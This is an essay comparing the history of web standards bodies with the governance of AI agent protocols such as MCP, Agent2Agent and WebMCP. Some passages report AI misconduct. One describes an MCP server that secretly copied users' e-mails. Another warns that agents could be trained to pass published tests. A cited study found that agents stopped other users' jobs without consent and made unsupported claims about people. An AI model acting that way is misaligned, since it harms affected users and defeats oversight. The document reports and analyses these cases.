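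For example, suppose that *b* is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 10, and that *a* is −3. Users would learn nothing from a body that endorsed everything, so they would expect a value of −3 and stay away. If a stricter body endorsed only proposals with a *b* of at least −4, their average *b* would be 3, just enough for users to adopt them. But the sponsor would face a 30 per cent chance of rejection. If it conceded one point, it could use a body that accepted a *b* as low as −6, which would cut that chance to 20 per cent. A sponsor with an *a* of zero or more would need neither a strict body nor a concession.

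Sponsors of weak proposals therefore go to strict bodies and make large concessions, while sponsors of strong proposals go to friendly bodies and make small ones. Chiao and colleagues similarly found, in a database of nearly 60 standards bodies, that those more favourable to sponsors generally asked for fewer concessions.

The browser makers chose standards bodies much as this model predicts. In 2004 they still planned to seek a formal body's approval, but once browser makers were using their text, they could rely on a body they controlled. The model's prediction about concessions fits less well. WHATWG is about as friendly to browser makers as a body could be, yet since 2017 it has required broad royalty-free patent commitments. This is probably because the same companies own the patents and build the browsers, so each receives the promises it makes to the others. Lerner and Tirole's basic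 model treats sponsors and users as separate groups, and only an extension covers sponsors who also use the standard.

Simcoe and Watson ask why incompatible standards survive when people benefit from having one. In their basic model, each of two firms gains *b* from using its own technology and *c* if both use the same one. They distinguish several situations:

- Forking happens when one firm wants compatibility and the other does not, so *c* is positive for one and negative for the other. If both care more about using their own technology, they simply go separate ways. If compatibility matters more to them, one keeps trying to connect and the other keeps trying to prevent it.
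- Fragmentation happens when both firms want a common standard, and want it more than they want their own technology, but each holds out for its own.
- Splintering happens when many firms choose independently. A firm that changes alone gains nothing, so they have to move together, as American railways did with the width of their tracks.

The two HTML standards of 2012 to 2018 look most like fragmentation. Both organisations wanted a single HTML, but each preferred its own way of producing it. In the model, if neither side can predict what the other will do, each sticks to its own technology with probability (*b* + *c*)/2*c*, which is 75 per cent when *b* is 2 and *c* is 4. They choose the same technology only 37.5 per cent of the time, and each gets 3 points on average. A side that gives way for certain gets 4. W3C's decision to give way in 2019 makes sense on this reasoning. Its position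 was also weaker than the model assumes, because browser makers mostly did not follow its version.

Simcoe and Watson use the browser war of the 1990s as an example of forking. Microsoft added its own features to HTML and Java because open standards threatened the dominance of Windows. Simcoe and Watson compare this with AOL, which had the largest instant messaging service and blocked rivals that tried to connect without permission. By 2004 Microsoft was barely developing Internet Explorer, so WHATWG's founders could expect their scripts for it to keep working. If Microsoft had kept changing its browser to break those scripts, as AOL changed its service to block rivals, the compatible design might not have been enough.

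### Three other standards

JavaScript is formally called ECMAScript, and its standard is maintained by a committee of Ecma International, a Swiss standards body. In 2007 members led by Mozilla and Adobe were designing a much larger fourth edition, with classes, packages and optional type checking. Microsoft and Yahoo objected that it was "essentially a new language" and proposed modest repairs to the third edition. At a meeting that November, all nine organisations present supported continuing with the fourth edition, and five also supported the repairs. But Adobe withdrew in June 2008, and in July the committee agreed to concentrate on the repairs, which it published in December 2009. Eich announced in *ECMAScript Harmony* that packages, namespaces and early binding, all central to the old design, were "off the table for good".

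Wirfs-Brock and Eich, who had represented Microsoft and Mozilla on opposite sides, record several explanations for the failure. Adobe's engineers said the opposition was stalling their work. Cormac Flanagan, a university researcher on the committee, thought the opposition had never been fatal and that the type system depended on unsolved research problems. Microsoft's refusal was also less firm than it looked, since Wirfs-Brock feared by June that the company would give in for business reasons. Compatibility probably mattered more. Older browsers ignore an HTML attribute they do not know, but new JavaScript syntax can stop them from reading a script at all, so the repairs were designed to avoid new syntax. The losing side did not leave to found a WHATWG for JavaScript, and had little reason to, because browser makers already had a strong position inside this formal body. Ecma International's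 *Revised minutes of the 5th meeting of Ecma TC39* (2008) show that Microsoft, Mozilla, Opera and Google attended the July meeting, when Google was about to release Chrome.

Google had even more freedom with SPDY, a faster way of carrying web pages that it announced in 2009, because it owned both a browser and some of the world's busiest sites. It could use SPDY between the two without asking anyone, and Chrome fell back to ordinary HTTP everywhere else. Google still took SPDY to the IETF, which used it as the starting point for HTTP/2. The IETF replaced SPDY's header compression, which had proved vulnerable to attack, and published HTTP/2 in 2015. Google then dropped SPDY from Chrome. Google was also using QUIC, a replacement for the lower-level protocol that carries web traffic, by 2013 and took it to the IETF in 2015. The IETF replaced Google's encryption protocol with the standard one,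 TLS, and published the final version in 2021. Implementers who can act alone may therefore still choose a formal body. The IETF was willing to start from Google's working designs, and its participants built the servers and networks Google did not control. Google's choice supports the view that W3C lost HTML partly through its own decision in 2004, and it resembles Farrell and Saloner's mixture of negotiating and acting.

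Do Not Track shows the limits of the browser makers' power. It was a one-line signal, `DNT: 1`, that a browser sent to ask a site not to track its user. W3C set up a group in 2011 to define how sites should respond, and all the major browsers offered the signal by the end of 2012. It broke no pages and had the browser makers' support, but most sites ignored it. It depended on sites and advertising companies to implement it, and a site that obeyed would lose advertising income whether or not others obeyed. As in the version of the game where switching is never worthwhile, an endorsement could not have helped. Microsoft made matters worse by planning to turn the signal on by default in Internet Explorer 10, which let advertisers argue that it no longer expressed a user's choice. W3C closed the group in 2019 without a Recommendation. A similar signal, Global Privacy Control, has had more effect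 in California, where the law requires many businesses to obey it. In 2022 the cosmetics chain Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a case that partly concerned its failure to do so. Apple and Mozilla also made progress by blocking many tracking cookies in their own browsers, which they could do without any site's agreement.

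## 2024 to 2026: AI developers write and govern the protocols for agents

Like Do Not Track, a protocol for AI agents works only if the software at both ends follows it. But both sides usually benefit from following an agent protocol. An AI application is more useful if it can search a company's documents or book a train, and the company that offers such a tool reaches more users.

Without a common protocol, developers need a separate adapter for every pairing of an application with a tool. Ten applications and 200 tools could require 2,000 adapters. If all support the same protocol, developers write only 210 pieces of software, one for each application and each tool. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the Model Context Protocol (MCP) as a response to this problem, which earlier plug-in systems handled poorly.

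### One tool call from start to finish

Suppose a user asks an AI application for the next train from Leeds to York, and a railway company runs an MCP server, a program that offers tools to AI applications. Under the current version of MCP, this is what happens:

1. The application asks the server for a list of its tools. For each tool, the server returns a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema, which specifies the arguments the tool accepts.
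2. The application gives this list to its language model, along with the user's question.
3. The model chooses a tool and fills in the arguments. It only produces text, so it cannot contact the server itself.
4. The application sends the server a request, shown here without its details about the application and the protocol version:

   `{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 1, "method": "tools/call", "params": {"name": "find_trains", "arguments": {"from": "Leeds", "to": "York"}}}`

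5. The server looks up the timetable with its own code and sends back a reply with the same number. In simplified form:

   `{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 1, "result": {"content": [{"type": "text", "text": "09:15, platform 2"}]}}`

6. The application passes the reply to the model, which answers the user or calls another tool.

The messages use JSON-RPC, an older general format for asking another program to run a function. Because the application is between the model and the server, it can ask the user for permission or refuse a call. If the server needs input during a call, such as confirmation before it buys a ticket, it returns a request for that input, and the application repeats the call with the user's answer.

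An agent using MCP learns what a tool does and how to call it, but not whether the tool is safe. Bucknall and colleagues describe an unofficial MCP server for the e-mail service Postmark that worked normally for 15 versions. Its developer then added code that secretly copied users' e-mails to an outside server.

### What Agent2Agent adds

An MCP tool usually does one well-defined job. Agent2Agent, which Google released in April 2025, lets one agent give another a task without specifying how to do it. *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem* (Jones and Blount, 2026) gives the example of a restaurant that urgently needs ingredients. Its agent uses MCP to check the restaurant's stock and Agent2Agent to ask suppliers' agents for prices and delivery times.

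Each supplier's agent publishes an "agent card" describing what it can do and how to reach it. The restaurant's agent reads the card and sends a task. The task may take hours, so the supplier's agent can report progress, ask for a person's decision and deliver the result later. It does not have to reveal its model, instructions or tools, so companies can cooperate without exposing their systems to one another. However, Xiong and colleagues point out that this secrecy also makes it harder to find out what went wrong and who is liable.

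### From Anthropic's project to a shared foundation

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released MCP in November 2024. Its competitor OpenAI began supporting MCP across its products in March 2025. Google gave Agent2Agent to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, in June 2025. In August IBM merged its own protocol for communication between agents into Agent2Agent, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026).

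On 9 December 2025 the Linux Foundation (2025) announced the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), a fund within its organization. Anthropic contributed MCP. OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a format for giving instructions to coding agents, and the payments company Block contributed an agent program called goose. Agent2Agent moved to AAIF on 17 August 2026, which put the leading protocols for tools and for communication between agents under the same foundation.

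MCP spread quickly. Bucknall and colleagues cite a count of over 70,000 potential MCP servers in February 2026, 15 months after the release, and note that the internet took about two decades to reach a similar number of computers. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) put downloads of MCP's development kits at over 400 million a month, four times the number at the start of the year. Model Context Protocol (2026) reported close to half a billion on the same day. Downloads are a poor measure of use because automated systems fetch the same software repeatedly. Anthropic's directory listed just over 950 servers, which millions of people used every day, so many of the 70,000 are probably small or experimental.

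The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) had fewer than 40 members at its launch and 247 by 13 August 2026, according to the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members* (2026). More than 150 organisations back the Agent2Agent protocol. Huawei, for example, uses it to connect the assistant on its phones to the agents inside apps. The Chinese messaging service WeChat is adopting it so that phone assistants can send messages and start calls.

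### Who decides what MCP contains

AAIF's board controls the foundation's budget and reviews proposals for new projects. MCP's own maintainers decide what the protocol contains, and its governance rules arrange them in a hierarchy.

MCP has two lead maintainers, David Soria Parra of Anthropic and Den Delimarsky. They can veto any decision, and they appoint and remove the core maintainers. They hold the role for life, though they can step down. Justin Spahr-Summers, who invented MCP with Soria Parra, has stepped down. Delimarsky became a lead maintainer in April 2026.

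Six core maintainers rank below them, direct the specification, and meet every two weeks to vote on proposals. They include Nick Cooper of OpenAI and Clare Liguori of Amazon Web Services. Other maintainers handle specific areas, such as documentation or the development kits.

Anyone can propose a change to the protocol by writing a Specification Enhancement Proposal, finding a maintainer to sponsor it, and taking it through drafting, review and implementation. But only a lead maintainer can propose a change to the governance rules. That change then needs approval from two thirds of the core maintainers and from the Linux Foundation company that legally holds the project.

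MCP's rules reserve no seats for companies. A core maintainer who changes jobs keeps the role, so an employer cannot simply send a replacement. But Bucknall and colleagues found in October 2026 that all of MCP's leaders worked for AAIF's eight largest members.

### Who runs the foundation

The Agentic AI Foundation has eight platinum members: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Each pays at least $350,000 a year and appoints one person to the Governing Board. The foundation's charter limits platinum membership to eight, and by April 2026 its *Members* page marked that tier as "Not Available".

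Gold members each pay at least $200,000 and share one seat on the board. Alibaba, Visa and Wells Fargo have been among them since August 2026. Silver members pay between $5,000 and $95,000, depending on their size, and like associate members, they have no seat.

The board has also set up a Technical Committee, which reviews projects that want to join. Only platinum members have representatives on it, one each. One of MCP's lead maintainers chairs the committee, and a core maintainer is its co-chair. Another core maintainer sits on both the committee and the board.

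The charter also gives extra power to the companies that contributed projects during a three-year "startup period". According to Bucknall and colleagues, Anthropic, Block and OpenAI can each veto charter amendments, new policies, an increase in the number of platinum members, and additional projects. Google and Microsoft have no such veto, although each has the same vote on the board as the other three.

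### How AAIF compares with similar bodies

Bucknall and colleagues compared AAIF with two other Linux Foundation funds. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) hosts software for running services in data centres, and the PyTorch Foundation hosts a widely used toolkit for building AI models. Their boards give smaller members more seats:

| Membership | AAIF | CNCF | PyTorch Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
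| Platinum | One seat each, for at most eight members | One seat each | One seat each |
| Gold | One seat in total | One seat for every five members, up to three | One seat for every three members |
| Silver | None | One seat for every ten members, up to three | One seat for every ten members, up to three |
| Others | None | The chairs of two advisory and technical bodies, and two developers whom the projects elect | One associate member and one person from the technical council |

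Fifteen gold members would hold one board seat at AAIF, three at CNCF and five at PyTorch. Unlike AAIF, CNCF and PyTorch do not limit the number of platinum members or have a startup period with vetoes. CNCF also lists neutrality among its values and has a separate board for organisations that use its software but do not sell it.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) has no members, and anyone can join a working group. A committee of ten people, drawn at random from regular participants, appoints the IETF's leaders, mostly for two years. If 20 eligible participants sign a petition to remove a leader, the IETF sets up another randomly chosen committee, which can do so by a three-quarters majority. MCP and AAIF have no comparable procedure.

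The IETF's openness also has limits. Companies pay employees to take part full-time, and the most influential tenth of contributors wrote between 32 and 42 per cent of the IETF's drafts in the 2010s. Critics say its confrontational style drives away non-profits. Bucknall and colleagues therefore use it as an example of how to hold leaders to account, but do not want AAIF to copy it.

### The criticism and the replies

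Bucknall and colleagues worry that MCP's leaders could favour their employers' products, block features that help competitors, or leave out security measures that their employers dislike. They object that outsiders could do little about it and that AAIF has no published policy on conflicts of interest, though they do not claim that anyone has abused their position in these ways. They think this matters because MCP's stewards call the protocol critical infrastructure for AI.

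AAIF defends itself as neutral ground, arguing that direct competitors would not cooperate on Agent2Agent if one of them controlled it. In October 2026, AAIF reported on a conference discussion of MCP among maintainers from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the software company Solo.io. According to its *Maintainer Roundtable at AGNTCon*, they credited a neutral foundation with bringing together companies that might otherwise never have met. This defence answers the fear that one company will dominate, but not the objection that eight companies hold nearly all the power.

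MCP's maintainers also defend keeping the core group small. They deliberately limit the number of core maintainers "to ensure coherent technical vision while the project scales", according to the project's description of the role, and delegate work to other maintainers. When they introduced the hierarchy in 2025, they warned that the protocol could fragment without formal governance. Bucknall and colleagues accept that concentrated power might help security, since leaders could impose a necessary but unpopular measure. But they point out that only the startup period has an end date, so the arrangements could easily outlast the rapid growth that is supposed to justify them.

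Unhappy developers could also fork MCP, because its licence allows anyone to copy and change it. Bucknall and colleagues doubt that a fork could compete, since MCP is already widely used and many of the companies that might pay for a fork support MCP through AAIF. A fork also wouldn't help people who depend on systems that use MCP but don't develop software themselves.

MCP's two lead maintainers cannot make it more accountable on their own, because the core maintainers have to approve any such change. The claim that only two people can decide this therefore goes slightly too far. The lead maintainers can still prevent the change, however, and they can replace core maintainers who disagree. PyTorch is the most useful comparison, because it also has a lead maintainer with the final say, but a large majority of its core maintainers can remove that person. MCP could adopt the same rule without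 enlarging the small group that governs it or slowing its ordinary decisions.

### How MCP changes

The version of 28 July 2026 broke with earlier practice. Until then, an application had to introduce itself before it could use a tool:

| | November 2025 version | July 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| First message | The application and the server agree on a protocol version and features, and the server may issue a session number | The application calls the tool and includes its protocol version and features in the request |
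| Later messages | The application includes the session number every time, if it received one | The application includes the same details again |

Sessions caused trouble for busy services, which run many copies of a server and send each request to whichever copy is free. If one copy issued the session number, another might not recognise it and the call would fail. Operators had to send each user back to the same copy or store session data where all the copies could read it, but now any copy can answer any request.

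MCP's maintainers published a draft in advance and warned that it contained breaking changes. They said developers who had relied on session numbers would have to rewrite some of their software. In the announcement, Alex Salazar, who heads a company that builds on MCP, praised them for choosing "to do the hard work rather than paper over the gaps".

Under a new policy, a feature of MCP must keep working for at least twelve months after the maintainers mark it for removal. According to AAIF's comparison of the two versions, MCP previously had no formal policy on removing features, so breaking changes could arrive without warning.

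They were more cautious with Dynamic Client Registration, the method MCP first relied on to register applications. A server must identify an application before giving it access to private data, and under this method the application registers with each new server as it connects. Many server developers lacked the expertise to implement this safely. Bucknall and colleagues cite a study that tested servers requiring authorisation and found a registration flaw in 96.6 per cent of them. Some of these flaws let attackers intercept the codes that grant access.

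In November 2025 the maintainers moved to a method where applications publish a description of themselves at a fixed web address. They kept the old method as a fallback so that existing software would still work. In July 2026 they formally marked the old method for removal, but didn't set a date.

Another weakness has proved harder to fix. An application can start an MCP server on the user's own computer by running a command from a settings file. In April 2026, OX Security reported that MCP's official development kits pass this command to the operating system without checking it, so an attacker who can alter the file can run any program. Anthropic answered that this was not a flaw in MCP, because the protocol relies on the settings being trustworthy and leaves application developers to protect them. One proposed solution, letting applications start only verified servers, would have stopped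 every existing local server from starting until its developer adapted it.

Bucknall and colleagues expect such repairs to become harder as MCP spreads. Their main example is HTTPS, the encrypted way of loading web pages. The IETF published it in 2000, but in 2017 half of the most popular sites still used the unencrypted version by default. Adoption rose after free certificates became available, browsers began to warn users about unencrypted sites, and the US government required encryption on its own sites.

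### What formal standards bodies are doing

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started an AI Agent Standards Initiative in 2026. So far it has supported a paper on how agents should identify themselves and prove what they may do and a request for comments on agent security. This work could shape how companies use MCP, but it does not offer a rival message format. The International Telecommunication Union and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology have also begun writing standards for agents.

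The IETF has an indirect role because MCP's authorisation rules build on OAuth, an IETF standard for letting one program use another on a person's behalf. People have also submitted drafts to the IETF on how agents communicate. Anyone can submit a draft, and it has no official standing until the IETF approves it.

Bucknall and colleagues advise governments to accept that standards can come from outside formal bodies, which otherwise risk falling behind. They cite OSI, a set of network protocols that ISO and its partners designed in the 1980s. European governments and large computer makers backed it, but its committees tried to complete the specifications before anyone had working software, while the IETF's community built and tested its protocols as it wrote them. OSI was meant to replace the Internet's protocols, but by the early 1990s many of its designers were coordinating their work by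 e-mail over the Internet.

### WebMCP

Browser makers and AI developers meet directly in WebMCP, a proposal from Google and Microsoft. Despite its name, it does not use MCP's messages. It borrows MCP's way of describing a tool and lets a web page offer its own functions to an agent in the browser. With the details of the schema left out, a railway's page might contain this:

`document.modelContext.registerTool({name: "find_trains", description: "Find trains between two stations", inputSchema: {…}, execute: findTrains})`

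The agent can then call the function instead of working out which fields to fill in and which button to press. The function runs inside the page, so it can use the user's existing login. With ordinary MCP, the railway would have to build a separate server and handle the login there.

WebMCP comes from a W3C community group. *WebMCP connects the Web to AI Assistants and Agents* (Nabors, 2026) explains that it is therefore neither a W3C standard nor on the way to becoming one, although OpenAI and Google were already urging developers to adopt it. Google had offered an early preview in February 2026. Contributors to the W3C community notes objected to the procedure, not the design, because they thought a group should be able to deliberate on its own draft.

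Google then planned a public trial in Chrome versions 149 to 156 that would let websites register to use WebMCP with their visitors. Chromium's *Intent to Experiment* (2026) gave version 157 as the estimated release for WebMCP. On 5 November the unofficial guide *WebMCP* still listed it as on trial in Chrome and Microsoft's Edge, which share an engine, and as fully supported in OpenAI's desktop application. Google (2026) warned in its documentation that the design could change.

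Apple's WebKit team opposes the WebMCP proposal. According to Gustafson's *WebMCP Should Prioritize People over Agents*, the team objects that WebMCP gives agents a separate description of a page, when developers should improve the one that people, screen readers and agents already share. Mozilla found the idea interesting but had not taken a position.

W3C's Technical Architecture Group discussed WebMCP repeatedly in summer 2026. According to the minutes in W3C TAG's *Incubation* (2026), Marcos Cáceres, who had also worked on WebKit's response, feared it might have "the most significant impact on web architecture I've seen". Other members worried that a page could misuse what an agent knows about its user. Dominic Farolino of Google answered that agents already fill in ordinary forms and can already send personal data to the wrong site. He argued that no browser feature could solve this,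 because the agent may also be reading the user's e-mail. He thought the safeguards belonged in the agent.

Matthew Atkinson, a member of the group, accepted much of this but thought adding WebMCP to the web platform would make the problems worse if they remained unsolved. He also saw possible benefits for people with disabilities, who often do not discover features that could help them. But some developers had begun putting instructions for agents into attributes meant for screen readers, which could confuse the people who depend on them.

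Kilian Valkhof, who builds tools for testing WebMCP, likes the feature but objects that only agents can use it. In *WebMCP is an exciting feature built for the wrong target*, Valkhof (2026) proposes that browsers also show a page's functions to people, in a bar at the top of the window. A traveller could then search for trains in the same simple way on every railway's site, without asking an AI.

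## What the HTML case does and does not imply for standards between AI agents

Browser makers can refuse to build WebMCP, just as they refused to build DOM 4.1. MCP and Agent2Agent mostly run outside browsers, so other companies decide whether to build them. The table compares WHATWG's HTML with MCP, the most widely used protocol at AAIF.

| | HTML at WHATWG | MCP at AAIF |
|---|---|---|
| Who implements it | The makers of three browser engines | A few makers of popular AI applications, and the developers of tens of thousands of servers |
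| Who depends on it | Page authors, users and makers of assistive technology | Tool developers, users, and other people whom an agent's actions affect |
| What already exists | Pages from three decades, many of which nobody maintains | Servers written since November 2024, which their developers can often still update |
| Who holds seats | Four companies, for building an engine | Eight companies, which each pay at least $350,000 a year |
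| Who can appeal | Any participant, to those four companies | Anyone can argue for a change, but two lead maintainers have the last word |
| Who can fork it | Anyone, and W3C did so until 2019 | Anyone, but the likeliest backers of a fork already support MCP |
| Patents | Participants make promises about the whole text, at each Review Draft | Contributors license the patents that their own contributions need |

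The two cases are most alike in who implements the standard. A page author uses what Chrome, Safari and Firefox support, and the developer of an MCP server uses what ChatGPT, Claude and a few other applications support. If a popular application doesn't support a feature of MCP, server developers have little reason to use it. The makers of these applications therefore have much the same power as browser makers, and several of these companies employ MCP's leaders.

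MCP's maintainers have more freedom to change their standard than WHATWG, which can't tell the author of a page from 1998 to rewrite it. MCP's maintainers could drop sessions in July 2026 and tell developers to rewrite their software, because somebody has to keep a server running and can usually update it.

AAIF's board is also a little broader than WHATWG's Steering Group, because it includes Bloomberg, which mainly sells financial information, while the Steering Group includes no publisher. But the board does not decide what MCP contains.

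MCP's patent terms resemble WHATWG's before 2017. New contributions to MCP come under Apache 2.0, a software licence that covers a contributor's patents only where the contribution needs them. Patents that the contributor holds on other parts of the specification are not covered. The browser makers closed this gap for HTML in 2017 by making patent promises that covered the whole text.

### No formal body had an agent standard to lose

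When the browser makers left in 2004, W3C already had an HTML standard, a patent policy and a well-known name. These assets brought the browser makers back in 2007 and gave W3C something to bargain with in 2019. Formal standards bodies had nothing comparable for agents. W3C's *Call for Participation in AI Agent Protocol Community Group* (2025) appeared in May, six months after Anthropic released MCP. In January 2026 the IETF was still planning to draft a charter for a working group on agents. The IETF argued that a standards organisation brings in more points of view, and that the result usually reaches further than a single vendor's work. By then MCP had moved to the Linux Foundation, with the support of Anthropic's main competitors.

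Agent protocols began inside companies, so nobody took them away from a formal body. The most relevant part of HTML's history is therefore the period since December 2017, when implementers already controlled the text and had to decide how much say to give everyone else.

Formal standards bodies now have more modest aims. Le Hegaret (2026), in *W3C and the State of the Web in the AI Era*, wants W3C to become "the venue where AI and web stakeholders discuss" what agents are doing to the web. Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, finds less duplication between the two bodies' work on AI than might be expected. These two bodies, at least, are not repeating the 2012 to 2018 contest over HTML.

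### Other precedents

Writers on agent protocols have mostly looked to precedents other than WHATWG. *Towards an Agent-First Web* comes closest to using it, citing HTML's history as a warning, but expects agents to be harder to govern. Browser makers competed, but they all gained when pages worked in every browser. AI companies want free access to web pages, while publishers want to control that access and charge for it, so their interests are "structurally opposed". This conflict is a good reason to doubt that the HTML precedent applies to access and payment. It matters less for tool calls, where a railway that runs an MCP server, for example, wants agents to use it.

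Bucknall and colleagues prefer the comparison with the internet's own protocols, but acknowledge that those came from decades of publicly funded research, whereas companies developed the agent protocols in months. HTML is the better match in this respect, because people with browsers to promote wrote much of it.

*How to Prevent Open Standards from Getting Captured Again* uses Android, Google's operating system for phones, as its example. Android's core is open source, but phone makers who wanted any of Google's apps had to install all of them and make some of Google's services the default. Many other apps came to depend on those services. In 2018 the European Union ruled much of this illegal and fined Google €4.34 billion.

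An AI company could likewise leave MCP open and still favour its own tools. Since March 2025, OpenAI has offered developers agents that run entirely on its servers. Its own search tool runs there too, while every call to an outside MCP tool has to travel to another company and back. The essay proposes letting developers host their MCP tools on the AI company's machines, next to the agent. It describes a risk more than an actual harm, and it credits OpenAI and Anthropic with proposing some of their improvements as a shared extension to MCP. But HTML's history could easily lead us to miss the essay's point that even perfectly fair rules for writing MCP would not stop a company from making its own tools faster.

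Xiong and colleagues are more optimistic, because AAIF brought competitors into a neutral setting while the protocols were still new. The dates support their view, since WHATWG worked for thirteen years before it had a patent policy and a formal structure, while MCP had a foundation after thirteen months.

### Four lessons for AI developers

**A formal body cannot impose what developers will not build.** This limit applied to XForms, `longdesc` and DOM 4.1. In July 2009 Hickson wrote that specification writers have "zero power" over implementers. He had decided that HTML5 would contain only features that browser makers had committed to support. The blog post *A new way of writing a standard* called this decision intriguing but reported that Shelley Powers hated it because it gave every browser maker a veto.

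Jonas Sicking of Mozilla thought Hickson had overstated the point, and listed three technologies that his browser had supported although its developers did not want them (Sicking 2009). They added one programming interface partly to pass Acid3, a public test of browsers. They added SVG because web authors needed some format for drawings. Their predecessors at Netscape added P3P, a format in which sites declare how they use personal data, under pressure from the community and government. Mozilla removed P3P when the pressure disappeared. So outsiders can make it harder for browser makers to refuse a technology, at least for a time.

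Nottingham (2026) observes in *The Power of 'No' in Internet Standards* that companies seldom openly refuse a proposed standard. Instead, they raise concerns, put off reviewing the specification, or narrow it until little remains. MCP's leaders could lose a security measure this way without anyone vetoing it. Apple has opposed WebMCP openly, which at least gives WebMCP's supporters an argument to answer.

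**Early choices become hard to reverse.** Besides HTTPS, Bucknall and colleagues cite IPv6, a new version of the internet's addressing system. It dates from 1998 but still reaches only about half of internet users, because it does not work with the old version and the first adopters had to bear the cost. Hemanth, a developer, asks whether the people building agent protocols are making something temporary or permanent. WebMCP is still changing. According to Nabors, its designers removed two functions in March 2026 and later moved the whole interface to a different object.

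The most urgent choice for MCP may be how agents get permission to act. At the Agentic AI Foundation's roundtable in October, maintainers agreed that existing systems suit people, who get broad access after slow checks. Agents need narrow permissions that somebody can grant quickly and withdraw easily, and the standards for this are incomplete.

**A formal body can gain some influence by offering patent terms and endorsement, but that influence may not last.** W3C's patent policy attracted browser makers until they wrote their own. Under the 2019 memorandum, W3C relies on WHATWG's patent policy when it endorses a draft. W3C can still submit endorsed drafts to ISO after giving the WHATWG Steering Group 30 days' notice, and ISO recognition might matter to a government that has to buy products meeting ISO standards. A formal body could offer AI developers similar recognition and patent promises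 that cover all of MCP, but its patent promises would lose their value once AAIF arranged such promises itself.

**People who build no implementation depend on appeals.** Robertson (2026), in *A W3C council must give reasons*, points out that the W3C councils that rule on formal objections must give the losers a written explanation, while WHATWG's Steering Group only has to give them a decision. A written explanation does not change any browser, but the losers can use it to decide what to argue next. The supporters of `longdesc` reopened their case by supplying the use cases the chairs had found missing. A critic of MCP has to persuade its leaders, and nobody outside the leadership can remove them.

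### Rules of conduct and the prisoner's dilemma

These lessons come from a standard for web pages, and they apply best to message formats, which need little outside enforcement. If a railway's server requires an argument called `from` and an application sends `origin`, the call fails and the user can't buy a ticket. Both developers notice and want to fix it. This is the coordination game described earlier, in which each side does best by doing what the other does.

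People also want standards for how agents behave. In October 2026 W3C's Technical Architecture Group published *User Agents* (Yasskin and Capadisli, 2026), a note on the duties that browsers and other software owe their users. It lists protection, honesty and loyalty. Neither W3C nor its members have endorsed the note. Other possible rules would require agents to keep commitments to one another, or to disclose conflicts of interest, such as a commission from a seller.

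Suppose two developers, A and B, provide agents that trade with each other on behalf of small businesses. Both advertise that they follow a standard under which an agent keeps its agreements. An agent that quietly drops an agreement when a better offer arrives does well for its own user and leaves the other user with nothing. The numbers are again illustrative, and A's result comes first:

| | B's agents keep agreements | B's agents break them |
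|---|---|---|
| A's agents keep agreements | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A's agents break them | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B's agents keep their agreements, A gets 5 points by breaking its own and 3 by keeping them. If B's agents break theirs, A gets 1 point by breaking its own and 0 by keeping them. Either way, A does better by breaking its agreements, and the same is true for B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both end up with 1 point although they could have had 3.

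An endorsement cannot solve this problem. If A thinks B will keep its agreements with probability *p*, keeping its own agreements is worth 3*p* to A. Breaking them is worth 5*p* + (1 − *p*), or 4*p* + 1, which is always *p* + 1 more. In the browser makers' game, a formal body could help by raising *p* above 62.5 per cent, but here A does better by breaking its agreements even if it trusts B completely. A gains most from cheating when B is certain to be honest. Both developers therefore have a reason to claim that they conform while their agents deviate.

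Detection can change the result. Suppose a developer who cheats is caught with probability *q* and then loses *F* points in fines or lost customers. Cheating an honest partner is then worth 5 − *qF* points on average, so honesty is the better choice once *qF* is above 2. The chance of detection has to exceed 20 per cent if the penalty is 10 points, or 50 per cent if it is 4.

Repeated dealings can also help. If each developer responds to one broken agreement by breaking all later ones, keeping agreements is in each developer's interest as long as the chance of another deal is at least 50 per cent each time. But this works only if the victim can tell whether the other side cheated or, say, ran out of stock.

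Not every rule of conduct creates this problem, since a user soon notices when an agent fails to book a train, but rules that require agents to declare their purpose probably do. *Towards an Agent-First Web* proposes that agents state in every request who they are, whom they represent and what they want. It accepts that some will lie, citing a dispute over the AI search company Perplexity. A cryptographic signature can show who sent a request, but not whether the stated purpose is true. The paper suggests watching for suspicious behaviour, such as reading far more pages than one person could need, but acknowledges that this monitoring threatens privacy.

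### Testing a browser and testing an agent

The public browser tests work because each has a right answer, and an engine that passes once will normally pass again. Cheating would also be pointless, because an engine that builds the right document tree has done what the test is meant to check.

An agent may act differently each time it runs, and its behaviour depends on its instructions, its user and the other agents it meets. Bucknall and colleagues add that developers update the underlying models often, so an agent's weaknesses can change within months. A developer could also train an agent to behave well in published test scenarios without making it reliable in other situations. Testers therefore need many runs, new scenarios and repeated checks, and even then they learn only how often the agent behaved well under the conditions they tried.

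### What happens when each user has their own agent

Agents can also fail one another without any developer trying to cheat. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) simulated users with different goals who shared a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a queue for merging code, or a group order or booking. In each of 77 scenarios, it compared a team, in which every user had their own agent, with a coordinator, which was a single agent serving everyone.

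Teams did worse than the coordinator in all four settings. With the shared computing budget, the coordinator achieved 64 per cent of the best possible result, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message one another achieved 30 per cent, and teams that could not communicate achieved 7 per cent. Larger teams also had more idle members. Among Claude Sonnet 5 agents, the share that took any action fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of sixteen.

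GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so a rule requiring consent might protect individual users but lower the group's total. In the group orders and bookings, agents in over half of the Claude teams' runs made a claim about somebody that they had no information to support. An AI judge identified both the interference and these claims, and the researchers did not check its labels against human judgments.

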